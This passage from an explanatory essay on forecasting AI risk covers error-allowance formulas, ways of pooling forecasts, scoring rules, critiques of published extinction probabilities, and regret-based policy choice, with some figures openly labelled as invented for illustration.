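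Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on the weaknesses of such models. Incident reports rarely record whether the attackers used AI, and soon there may be few attacks without AI to compare them with. Because experts are scarce, some modellers ask language models for estimates, and so rely on AI to judge how dangerous AI is. Most current models also treat their inputs as independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably good at avoiding detection too. But modelling the links between inputs takes a lot of work, because ten inputs form 45 pairs.

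The workshop also concluded that many of these models give only a lower bound, as Carlsmith's chain does, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. The models also suit only certain kinds of impact. Murray and colleagues designed their method for attacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and don't claim that it works for effects that spread gradually through society, such as labour market disruption.

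In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller varies one input at a time and records how the result changes. When a model only multiplies its inputs, a 10% change in any of them changes the result by 10%, so the most important inputs are those with the widest plausible range. In Carlsmith's chain, raising the last premise from 95% to certainty adds only 0.3 percentage points to the total. If the third premise could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%, the total could be anywhere from 1.3% to 10%. To improve the estimate, a researcher should therefore study how hard it is to build safe systems before studying whether a permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe.

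A sensitivity analysis can't reveal a missing node or a wrong gate, because every run uses the same model structure. Allowing for such errors requires a separate estimate of the probability that the whole argument is wrong.

### Doubt about the argument itself

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

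P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose engineers calculate that an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that their argument has a serious flaw, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does. For her, the risk is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or about 1 in 2,000

Nearly all of her estimate comes from the possibility of an error in the engineers' argument. If they refined their figure to one in ten million, her estimate would hardly change. She would learn more if somebody checked the argument.

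An error rate of 1% is a reasonable assumption. In the hospital studies that Ord and colleagues review, staff got about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although patients' lives could depend on them. Apart from such errors of calculation, the model can be wrong, and so can the theory behind it. An American nuclear test in 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the expected four to eight because the designers had left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. The theory he relied on was incomplete because he didn't know about radioactivity, which supplies heat inside the planet.

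Long arguments are especially likely to contain errors. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists estimated that its chance of destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, far larger than the risk they had calculated. Other researchers found a flaw after the collider had run for five years. Correcting it lowered the estimated risk, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would.

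The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. A flaw in an argument for safety doesn't show that the system is dangerous, so the reader has to use the estimate she would have made without the argument. If that estimate were 1 in 1,000 instead of 5%, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 1 in 90,000.

The formula also applies to proofs. If someone proved that no AGI could wipe out humanity, P(X|A) would be zero and all the remaining risk would come from possible errors in the proof. Kornai estimates that at least one mathematics or physics paper in a million contains an error in reasoning. He divides three errors that he happens to describe by at most three million papers, so the true rate is surely much higher. Checking a proof by machine, as Fuenmayor and Benzmüller did with Gewirth's argument, reduces P(not A), but any doubts about the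 premises remain.

Allowing for error matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. The allowance that multiplied the engineers' figure by 500 would leave Carlsmith's 5% unchanged. Allowing for error can also lower a high estimate. If an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.9%, but has a 20% chance of being unsound, in which case the chance of catastrophe would be 5%, the overall chance is 81%.

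A second argument for the same conclusion helps if its errors are independent of the first argument's. If the engineers had another argument with a 10% chance of a flaw, both would be flawed only once in 1,000 times, and the risk from error would fall from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000. Physicists gave two such arguments that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. The first was that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. The second was that cosmic rays, which constantly strike dense stars, would also have made any black holes stable enough to be dangerous, and these would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Arguments about AGI are seldom so independent, because many share an assumption, such as that AGI will develop from present systems.

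### Pooling different estimates

Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 50%. The arithmetic mean is 25.5%. Alternatively, one can take the geometric mean of their odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds here are 1/99 and 1, so the pooled odds are

√(1/99 × 1) = 0.1005

which is a probability of about 9%.

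The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the two forecasters has the right model and nobody knows which. The risk then has a 50% chance of being 1% and a 50% chance of being 50%, and the rules of probability give the average as the overall risk. Ord and colleagues' formula is a weighted version of the same calculation, with one estimate that applies if the argument is sound and another that applies if it is unsound.

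People who prefer the geometric mean of odds usually think of the forecasters as interpreting the same evidence with different errors. If one forecaster tends to overstate the odds tenfold and the other to understate them tenfold, the errors cancel out. The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether one pools the forecasts before or after new evidence that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If a discovery triples the odds, for example, the forecasters' probabilities rise from 1% and 50% to 3% and 75%, and the geometric method gives 23% either way. The arithmetic mean gives 51% if one pools first and 39% if one pools afterwards. Defenders of the arithmetic mean can reply that the discovery also makes the second forecaster more credible, since he thought such a discovery more likely. If one changes the forecasters' weights accordingly, the answer is 51% in both cases.

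Each method is vulnerable to a different kind of overconfidence. If the first forecaster lowered her estimate from 1% to one in a million, the arithmetic mean would stay at about 25%, but the geometric method would give 0.1%. If she said zero, the geometric method would give zero, whatever the other forecaster thought. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimate, so one forecaster with a very high estimate can keep it high. The choice of method matters less when the estimates are closer together. For the medians of 12% and 2% from the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risk, the arithmetic mean is 7% and the geometric method gives 5%.

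Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Jackson and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI risk, but models of AGI have no track record to base the weights on. Jackson and colleagues also suggest looking at what the models agree on. Two models may give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard first. If their rankings differ too, comparing the models' assumptions may reveal which assumption causes the difference.

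### A worked estimate of one economic impact

The following example estimates how much AI will add to annual US economic growth in 2045–49. Some inputs are published and others are invented for illustration.

The baseline is growth of 1.7% a year, which Karger and colleagues give as the typical long-run forecast of government agencies and private forecasters. The economists they surveyed gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance, and their median forecast for growth after such progress was 3.5%, 1.8 percentage points above the baseline.

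For the other 86%, the example uses a model result from Aghion and Bunel, who calculated with one of their sets of inputs that AI would raise productivity growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year. The example assumes that economic growth would rise by the same amount and that the gain would last beyond the ten years they considered.

The economists may also be wrong about rapid progress. The example gives this an invented probability of 10% and, in that case, assumes growth of 18% a year, 16.3 percentage points above the baseline. The 18% figure comes from Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation, which is itself an illustration.

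| Case | Probability | Extra growth (points a year) | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is not rapid | 86% | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Progress is rapid and the economists are right | 12.6% | 1.8 | 0.23 |
| Progress is rapid and the economists are wrong | 1.4% | 16.3 | 0.23 |
| All cases | 100% | | 1.06 |

The expected impact is about 1.1 points a year. None of the cases has growth close to that average, so a forecaster should publish the whole table. The possible error contributes as much to the average as the economists' forecast for rapid progress, although it is only a ninth as likely.

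The calculation also omits the possibility that AI progress is slow until 2030 and rapid during the 2030s, which would make 0.7 points too low for the first case. The estimate could instead be too high, because the official baseline may already include some benefit from AI, which the example would then count twice. The calculation also treats the economists' medians as if they were averages.

Varying one input at a time shows which matters most:

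| Input | Range | Expected impact (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Model result if progress is not rapid | 0.07 to 1.24 points | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Economists' growth forecast for rapid progress | 1% to 7% | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Chance that this forecast is wrong | 1% to 30% (invented) | 0.9 to 1.5 |
| Probability of rapid progress | 6.7% to 20% | 0.9 to 1.2 |

The model result has the most influence on the combined estimate because it applies to the most likely case and published values vary widely. Acemoglu's inputs give the lowest value, and Aghion and Bunel's most optimistic inputs give the highest.

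The order changes if rapid progress is more likely. At a probability of 50%, varying the model result moves the expected impact by 0.6 points, compared with 2.7 points for the economists' growth forecast and 2.1 for the chance that they are wrong. Someone who expects rapid progress would therefore gain little from settling the dispute between Acemoglu and his critics, and would gain more from finding out how highly capable AI would affect growth.

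## Standards of rigour for estimates that cannot be tested in time

Nobody can check a forecast of growth in 2045–49 before 2050, and by then governments will have acted on it or ignored it. The forecaster can't earn trust as weather forecasters do, through years of mostly correct daily forecasts. But the forecaster can still make the forecast specific enough to be proved wrong, state its assumptions, test the method on questions that will be answered sooner, and let other people look for mistakes. A forecast that meets these standards can still be wrong, but the standards give readers some grounds for rejecting bad forecasts before the outcome is known.

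### Finding the claim and its assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues begin by looking for a claim that events could refute, because an argument about AI can seem to predict a great deal without making one. In 1961, for example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that no machine could match the human mind. He relied on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system able to do arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Lucas thought that people can see that such a statement is true, whereas a machine that follows the system's rules cannot. His conclusion puts no limit on what a machine could do in a test, so no test result would count against it. Armstrong and colleagues draw on the intuition behind his argument to make a weaker claim that programmers can test, which is that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI.

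People can abuse this method by broadening a claim they oppose until it is absurd, or by narrowing one they favour until nothing could refute it. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer listed both among his tricks for winning arguments.

Claims about impact also need to be specific enough to check. Carvalho's argument that elites will depend less on ordinary people once robots replace workers and soldiers specifies no date or measure. A more specific version could be that governments will cut spending on public education where AI has replaced most workers. Carvalho might reject this version, because a government could keep its schools open for other reasons, but the dispute would then be about something people can observe.

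The next step is to find what the argument takes for granted. Lucas assumed that a real program behaves like an ideal reasoner that instantly proves everything its rules allow. But people contradict themselves and carry on, and a program might too. Stating the assumption shifts the dispute from whether AI is possible to whether real programs resemble ideal reasoners, which computer scientists know something about. Armstrong and colleagues used the same method to divide Omohundro's thesis about AI drives into a weak claim and a strong one. When a forecaster extends a pattern without explaining it, Armstrong's team checks whether the pattern would have held if history had gone slightly differently.

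Stating an assumption explicitly usually makes a forecast less certain, because the forecast no longer covers futures in which the assumption is false. But the narrower forecast is more likely to be true.

Armstrong and colleagues also ask whether a goal requires "grind" or "insight". Grind means applying enough work and money to a problem that people know how to solve. Managers can often predict how long such a project will take if they aren't working on it. Insight means having a new idea, which nobody can schedule. For example, mathematicians have studied the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 and have no way to predict when someone will prove it.

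Many forecasts of AGI's impact involve both problems that need steady work and problems that need new insight. Building data centres and reorganising hospitals mostly take steady work, while making a very capable system reliably do what people intend (the control problem) may take insight. A forecaster can therefore give a narrower range for the cost of the data centres than for when the control problem will be solved. AI could also make some problems that now need insight solvable by steady work, because a million AI researchers could try many ideas at once.

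Even a good case that a route to artificial general intelligence needs only grind (sustained work and resources, rather than new insights) doesn't show that this route will get there first. Armstrong and colleagues thought one of the few convincing cases was for scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. Language models, which take a different route, have since advanced much faster.

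Readers can also introduce error, because they tend to trust a famous person's predictions on subjects outside that person's field. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reading such predictions without knowing who made them. If that isn't possible, readers can imagine that the author was the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and see whether their opinion of the prediction changes.

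### Four old predictions

Armstrong and colleagues applied these tools to famous predictions, judging each by what people knew when it was made. The 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College does surprisingly well by this standard. Its organisers understood that a computer can't solve hard problems by trying every possibility, and they divided intelligence into separate topics. They had often reduced complicated problems to simple models and then improved the models, and language looked like another such problem. Computers could already do calculations that otherwise required skilled people, so tasks that everyone finds easy seemed within reach.

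The hardware of the time also gave reason for doubt. The IBM 701, which one of the organisers had designed, had a memory of 73,728 bits, about nine kilobytes. Anyone who expected AI on such a machine had to assume most of the brain's processing was unnecessary. Armstrong and colleagues think the organisers needed only to be humbler in their proposal about which parts would turn out to be hard.

Hubert Dreyfus, who compared AI to alchemy in 1965, described a cycle in which early success leads to grand claims, then unexpected difficulties, then disappointment. He also explained why computers of the time would struggle with ambiguous sentences and context. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that he was often right for the right reasons, and that the best-qualified predictors had done worse than an outsider. But he went too far in suggesting that digital computers were close to their limit and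 that intelligent machines would have to be non-digital.

Events since 2014 have changed both verdicts. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet completed any of the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal. Language models running on digital computers now use language fluently and resolve many of the ambiguities that Dreyfus thought such computers couldn't handle. The Dartmouth group was right that machines could do this, but its timing was off by more than half a century. Dreyfus's prediction held for decades, until language models passed the limit he had claimed for digital computers. Neither foresaw the method. The Dartmouth group expected to describe intelligence precisely enough to program it, but language models learn from examples in ways their developers can only partly describe.

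The comparison is also weak evidence for trusting outsiders. People remember Dreyfus because he was right, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that most outsiders' predictions fail. The comparison does show that a predictor's qualifications aren't enough to decide whether to believe a prediction.

John Searle's "Chinese room" (1980) seems to predict nothing. Searle imagined himself in a locked room, following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese. His answers would be as good as a native speaker's, yet he would understand no Chinese. He concluded that a computer running the same instructions would not understand it either, however well it performed. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless extracted three predictions from the intuitions around the argument:

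- Philosophical progress on what understanding is would help people design better AI.
- Programs that manipulate labelled symbols, the main approach of the time, would fail.
- A team building AI from brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than a team using ordinary computers.

They counted the first two as correct in 2014 and thought it too early to judge the last. The first now looks doubtful, because language models owe much more to data and computing power than to philosophy. The second, that the symbolic approach would fail, still holds. The last has done badly. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a human and a computer program at the same time. The participants judged GPT-4.5, which runs on ordinary chips, to be the human 73% of the time. This result doesn't affect Searle's own argument,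 which was not about performance.

In 1999, Ray Kurzweil made many specific predictions about the year 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and gave the list in random order to nine volunteers, who made 531 assessments. The volunteers judged 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues consider this impressive for such specific claims. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned rated 102 of 108 predictions correct, or 127 of 147. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his model of steady exponential progress in computing deserves more trust than his personal judgement, because someone who misjudges his own results can't learn much from them.

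That favourable verdict has also weakened. In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and the volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false.

### Scoring forecasts that resolve early

A success rate of 42% is hard to interpret, because it depends on how difficult the predictions were. Forecasters who state probabilities can be compared more fairly if they all answer the same questions. The usual measure is the Brier score:

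score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 90%, her expected score rises to 0.25, the same as if she had reported 50%.

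In the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risk, the AI experts' median of 8.6% for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 would get a Brier score of 0.84, and the superforecasters' median of 2.3% would get 0.95. Both scores are poor, but a single question reveals little about a forecaster. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 90% ten times will be right eight times or fewer about a quarter of the time. Over 100 such forecasts, the same forecaster would be right 80 times or fewer only about once in 500 attempts, so that result would be strong evidence of overconfidence. These calculations assume that the questions are independent, which questions about AI seldom are.

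Sarma and colleagues propose frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away to find out who predicts AI well. They cite an experiment in forecasting AI test results that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most and were still doing so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. Skill at forecasting elections evidently doesn't transfer fully to AI benchmarks, and skill at forecasting benchmarks may not transfer to forecasting wages or wars.

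For questions about the distant future, organisers can use reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. In tests on the effects of Covid policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. The method works only if careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth. Once a tournament has published its medians, forecasters can also score well by repeating them.

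A modeller can also test a model on past data by hiding the most recent years, fitting the model to the rest and comparing its predictions with the hidden years. Roodman's growth curve does badly on the decades since the 1970s. But a modeller who already knows what happened can adjust the model until it fits. Publishing a forecast in advance avoids this problem. Kwa and colleagues published a trend in time horizons, and within nine months readers could see that it was too slow.

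### Independent checks and conflicts of interest

Climate scientists regularly rebuild one another's influential models and compare the results. Sarma and colleagues find little of this in AGI forecasting. Their example is "Biological Anchors", a forecast that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. She estimated, partly by comparison with the human brain, how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She also estimated when someone would be willing to pay for it. Her dates depend heavily on her assumptions about spending, computing requirements and software progress. Several critics discussed these assumptions, but nobody systematically reproduced the model, looked for coding errors or tried other values.

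Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent teams do this for all influential forecasts, publish how the result changes with each input, and build rival models with a different structure. Other teams would try to construct cases in which the forecast fails. Changing the inputs is the easiest part. But a model can give the same wrong answer for every plausible input, so this tests robustness rather than accuracy, as Armstrong and colleagues point out.

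Independence matters because AI companies produce much of the evidence. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. In 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking based on users' votes, and that version differed substantially from the one Meta released. Sarma and colleagues write that outside testers often get substantially lower scores than the developers report.

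Such episodes don't show that every company exaggerates, and companies can also have reason to understate their results. A company that wants investors gains from a high score in programming, while one that wants to avoid regulation gains from a low score in designing weapons. A forecaster therefore can't correct for the bias by lowering every figure. Outside testers reduce the problem but depend on the companies for access. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval for its account of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments and charities to pay for continuous testing outside the companies, with test questions that developers can't see in advance.

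### How sure, and how likely

A probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Engineers who have tested a pump 10,000 times might say that it has a 5% chance of failing this year, and Carlsmith gave the same chance that AI systems will take power from humanity. New information would hardly change the engineers' estimate but might easily double Carlsmith's, as happened within a year.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, rates confidence and likelihood separately. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high and reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. On its likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The panel usually attaches a likelihood only to findings in which it has high confidence.

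The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is the nearest equivalent for AI. It mostly describes in prose what researchers know, where evidence is missing and where experts disagree. It treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration before 2030 as all plausible. This avoids false precision, but "plausible" could mean a 5% chance to one minister and a 50% chance to another. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) describes a study in which 23 NATO officers gave widely different numbers for phrases such as "probably" and "almost certainly".

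Sarma and colleagues grade several signals that people use to forecast AGI. Their grades reflect how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurate it has been:

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | More computing power need not bring more capability |
| Investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and the groups surveyed are biased |
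| Continued gains from larger models | Medium | A change of method could break the pattern |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Nobody knows how fast AI will spread, and disciplines disagree |

The forecasts closest to AGI's actual impact thus get the lowest grade.

### Grading the methods

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, graded methods instead of signals. They reviewed 66 sources that put a number on the chance of human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a comparable disaster. For each method they asked how well it uses the available evidence (rigour), how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group can use it (accessibility), and how useful the results are to decision-makers (utility). These are some of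 their informal ratings:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments from our place in history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
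| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Careful adaptation of an established scientific model | High | High | Very low | High |

Every source on AI that Beard and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument. The method they rated highest, adapting an established model, is hardly available for AGI because no established model of AGI exists. Even when two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues found no single best method, but recommended wider use of structured techniques such as Delphi, in which experts give estimates, see each other's reasons and then revise their estimates.

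Seth Baum noticed from the ratings that the methods with the best results are the hardest to use. He made this point in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), his summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute of a reply to Beard and colleagues. He also argued that a probability of catastrophe means little until one says how bad an event must be to count. In the 2022 tournament, for instance, the AI experts' median estimate was four times as high for the death of a tenth of humanity as for extinction.

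Baum argues that a number is worth having only if it could change a decision. For example, if a measure reduces a risk and has no disadvantages, a government should adopt it whatever the size of the risk. Decision-makers are also often more interested in the analysis than in the resulting figure.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted the trade-off between rigour and accessibility but replied that their field could easily improve on both. Their original paper suggests training estimators to judge how uncertain they are. A few hours of training can teach most people to do this, yet few who publish estimates of existential risk report having had any.

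### The case against probabilities of catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go much further than Baum in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept forecasting as research and as an aid to private firms, but object to governments using probabilities of human extinction from AI. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for instance by banning the release of AI models that anyone can download, owes those people reasons they could accept. An expert's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction is not such a reason unless the expert can justify the number.

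A forecaster might justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, as an insurer justifies its estimate of a driver's crash risk by pointing to past crashes among similar drivers. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these cases helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which they consider the main uncertainties.

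When an estimate cannot be tested in time, a forecaster can sometimes base it on a theory that has been tested. To estimate the risk of human extinction from an asteroid, astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of recorded small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, the outcome depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that counting deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but that this figure would describe present AI and not the technology people are worried about.

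Estimates that cannot be tested in time have to rest on judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less, including a quarter who put it at practically zero. Their written reasons contained speculation about how an AI might behave but hardly any quantitative models.

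Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's success with elections is no evidence of skill at predicting something as different as the impact of AGI. They also argue mathematically that a forecaster can greatly overestimate rare risks with almost no effect on their score. Suppose forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never reports less than 1%, even for a risk of one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G give different forecasts on few questions. Even on those, G's score is only slightly worse, because a forecast of 1% for an event that doesn't happen has a Brier score of only 0.0001. It would take about a trillion questions to show reliably that F is better, or about 100 million with a logarithmic score, which gives more weight to confident errors.

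This argument shows that an ordinary track record can't detect exaggerated small risks, but a track record made up only of forecasts about rare events could. Suppose G gave a 1% chance to each of 1,000 independent events whose true chance was one in a million. Probably none would happen. If G's forecasts were calibrated, the chance of that result would be only about 1 in 23,000, so G's error would be obvious. It would be harder to find 1,000 rare events that resemble the loss of control over an AI.

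Narayanan and Kapoor also expect published estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high estimate can signal loyalty to a community worried about AI. They mention reasons for underestimates only in passing, because they think the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict freedom. If they had to choose, they would trust superforecasters over AI experts. Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than AI experts have, which counts against this preference, but that record covers only capabilities and not catastrophes.

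### What the replies establish

One reply is that every decision implies a probability. For example, a government that turns down a safeguard as too expensive acts as if the danger were too unlikely to justify the cost. Hickman, who discloses that she works for the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast when they call policies that restrict AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Stating that forecast as a number would let others ask how much the risk would rise.

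Numerical estimates also let readers find contradictions before the outcome is known. Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, this person would raise the risk to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk alone contributes one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate, so the three numbers can't all be right. Hickman doesn't mention this, which suggests that even a professional can easily produce inconsistent estimates. Nobody could have found the mistake if the estimates had been given in words such as "very unlikely".

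She also values seeing how forecasts change. Metaculus users gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, about two weeks before it happened. They reacted to the news faster than many commentators did. Their success is weaker support for forecasts of extinction, because they had much more evidence to use, from troop movements and earlier invasions.

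Another approach is to publish a range. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI, but prefers to show the whole distribution, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. He warns that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the risk were equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 25%, the middle value would be 1% but the average would be 8.7%.

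A government needs the average to compare the expected loss with the cost of a safeguard, because the rare bad case accounts for most of that loss. It needs the range to decide whether to pay for more research first, since learning which of the three values is right could change its choice. High values pull up the average, which Narayanan and Kapoor see as a source of inflated estimates, but the estimate is inflated only if a reader takes the average for the most likely value. Giving a range doesn't answer their main objection, because its ends also need to be justified.

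A forecaster who gives a probability of catastrophe also has to state what preventive efforts it assumes. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact assuming nobody deflects the asteroid. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no such natural baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. A forecast of 5% might assume only present efforts, or it might assume that governments have responded, and these call for different policies.

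The replies show that governments can't avoid judging how likely a catastrophe is, and that explicit numbers are easier to criticise than vague words, but not that any published number is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore weaker against a policy that is justified whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 10% than against one that is justified only at 10%.

### Policies that work acceptably in many futures

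Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Sarma and colleagues similarly look for measures that do reasonably well in several futures. Their examples are government experts who understand AI, the ability to test AI systems, continuous tracking of capabilities, and international forums.

Planners can make this idea precise by calculating regret, the difference between a policy's result and the best result that any policy would have achieved in the same future. The following values are invented:

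| Policy | AI is safe | AI causes serious accidents | People lose control of AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 100 | 20 | −200 | 230 |
| Testing and monitoring | 90 | 60 | −20 | 50 |
| Long halt to development | 30 | 30 | 30 | 70 |

A planner who wants to keep the largest regret as small as possible chooses testing and monitoring, without giving any future a probability.

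By choosing testing, the planner avoids the worst mistakes but can miss the policy with the highest average value. If the three futures had probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%, having no new rules would be worth 93.8 on average and testing 87.7. If the probabilities were 20%, 20% and 60%, a halt would be worth 30 and testing 18.

Choosing which futures to list also requires a judgement of probability. If losing control were ten times as bad, at −2,000 without rules and −200 with testing, the largest regret from testing would be 230 and the planner would choose the halt. Someone who considers that future too unlikely would leave it off the list. Sarma and colleagues recognise that one can defend almost any safety spending by pointing to a catastrophe. They also warn that the harms of excessive caution are harder to see. Rules may favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can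 count the inventions that researchers never attempted.

Narayanan and Kapoor's condition is stricter than keeping regret small. In the table, testing is worth less than having no new rules if AI is safe, so it would fail their condition unless it had other benefits. Any measure that helps only in a disaster would also fail, because it would be wasted if no disaster happened. Applying the condition strictly means assuming that such protection isn't worthwhile, but whether it is depends on how likely the disaster is.

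Governments can reduce the burden of caution by starting with less demanding measures and tightening them as evidence arrives. Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which observations would prompt a review, but they advise against automatic triggers. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues also concede that if AGI arrives within a few years, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. A government's plan to adapt later therefore depends on a forecast that it will have time to do so.
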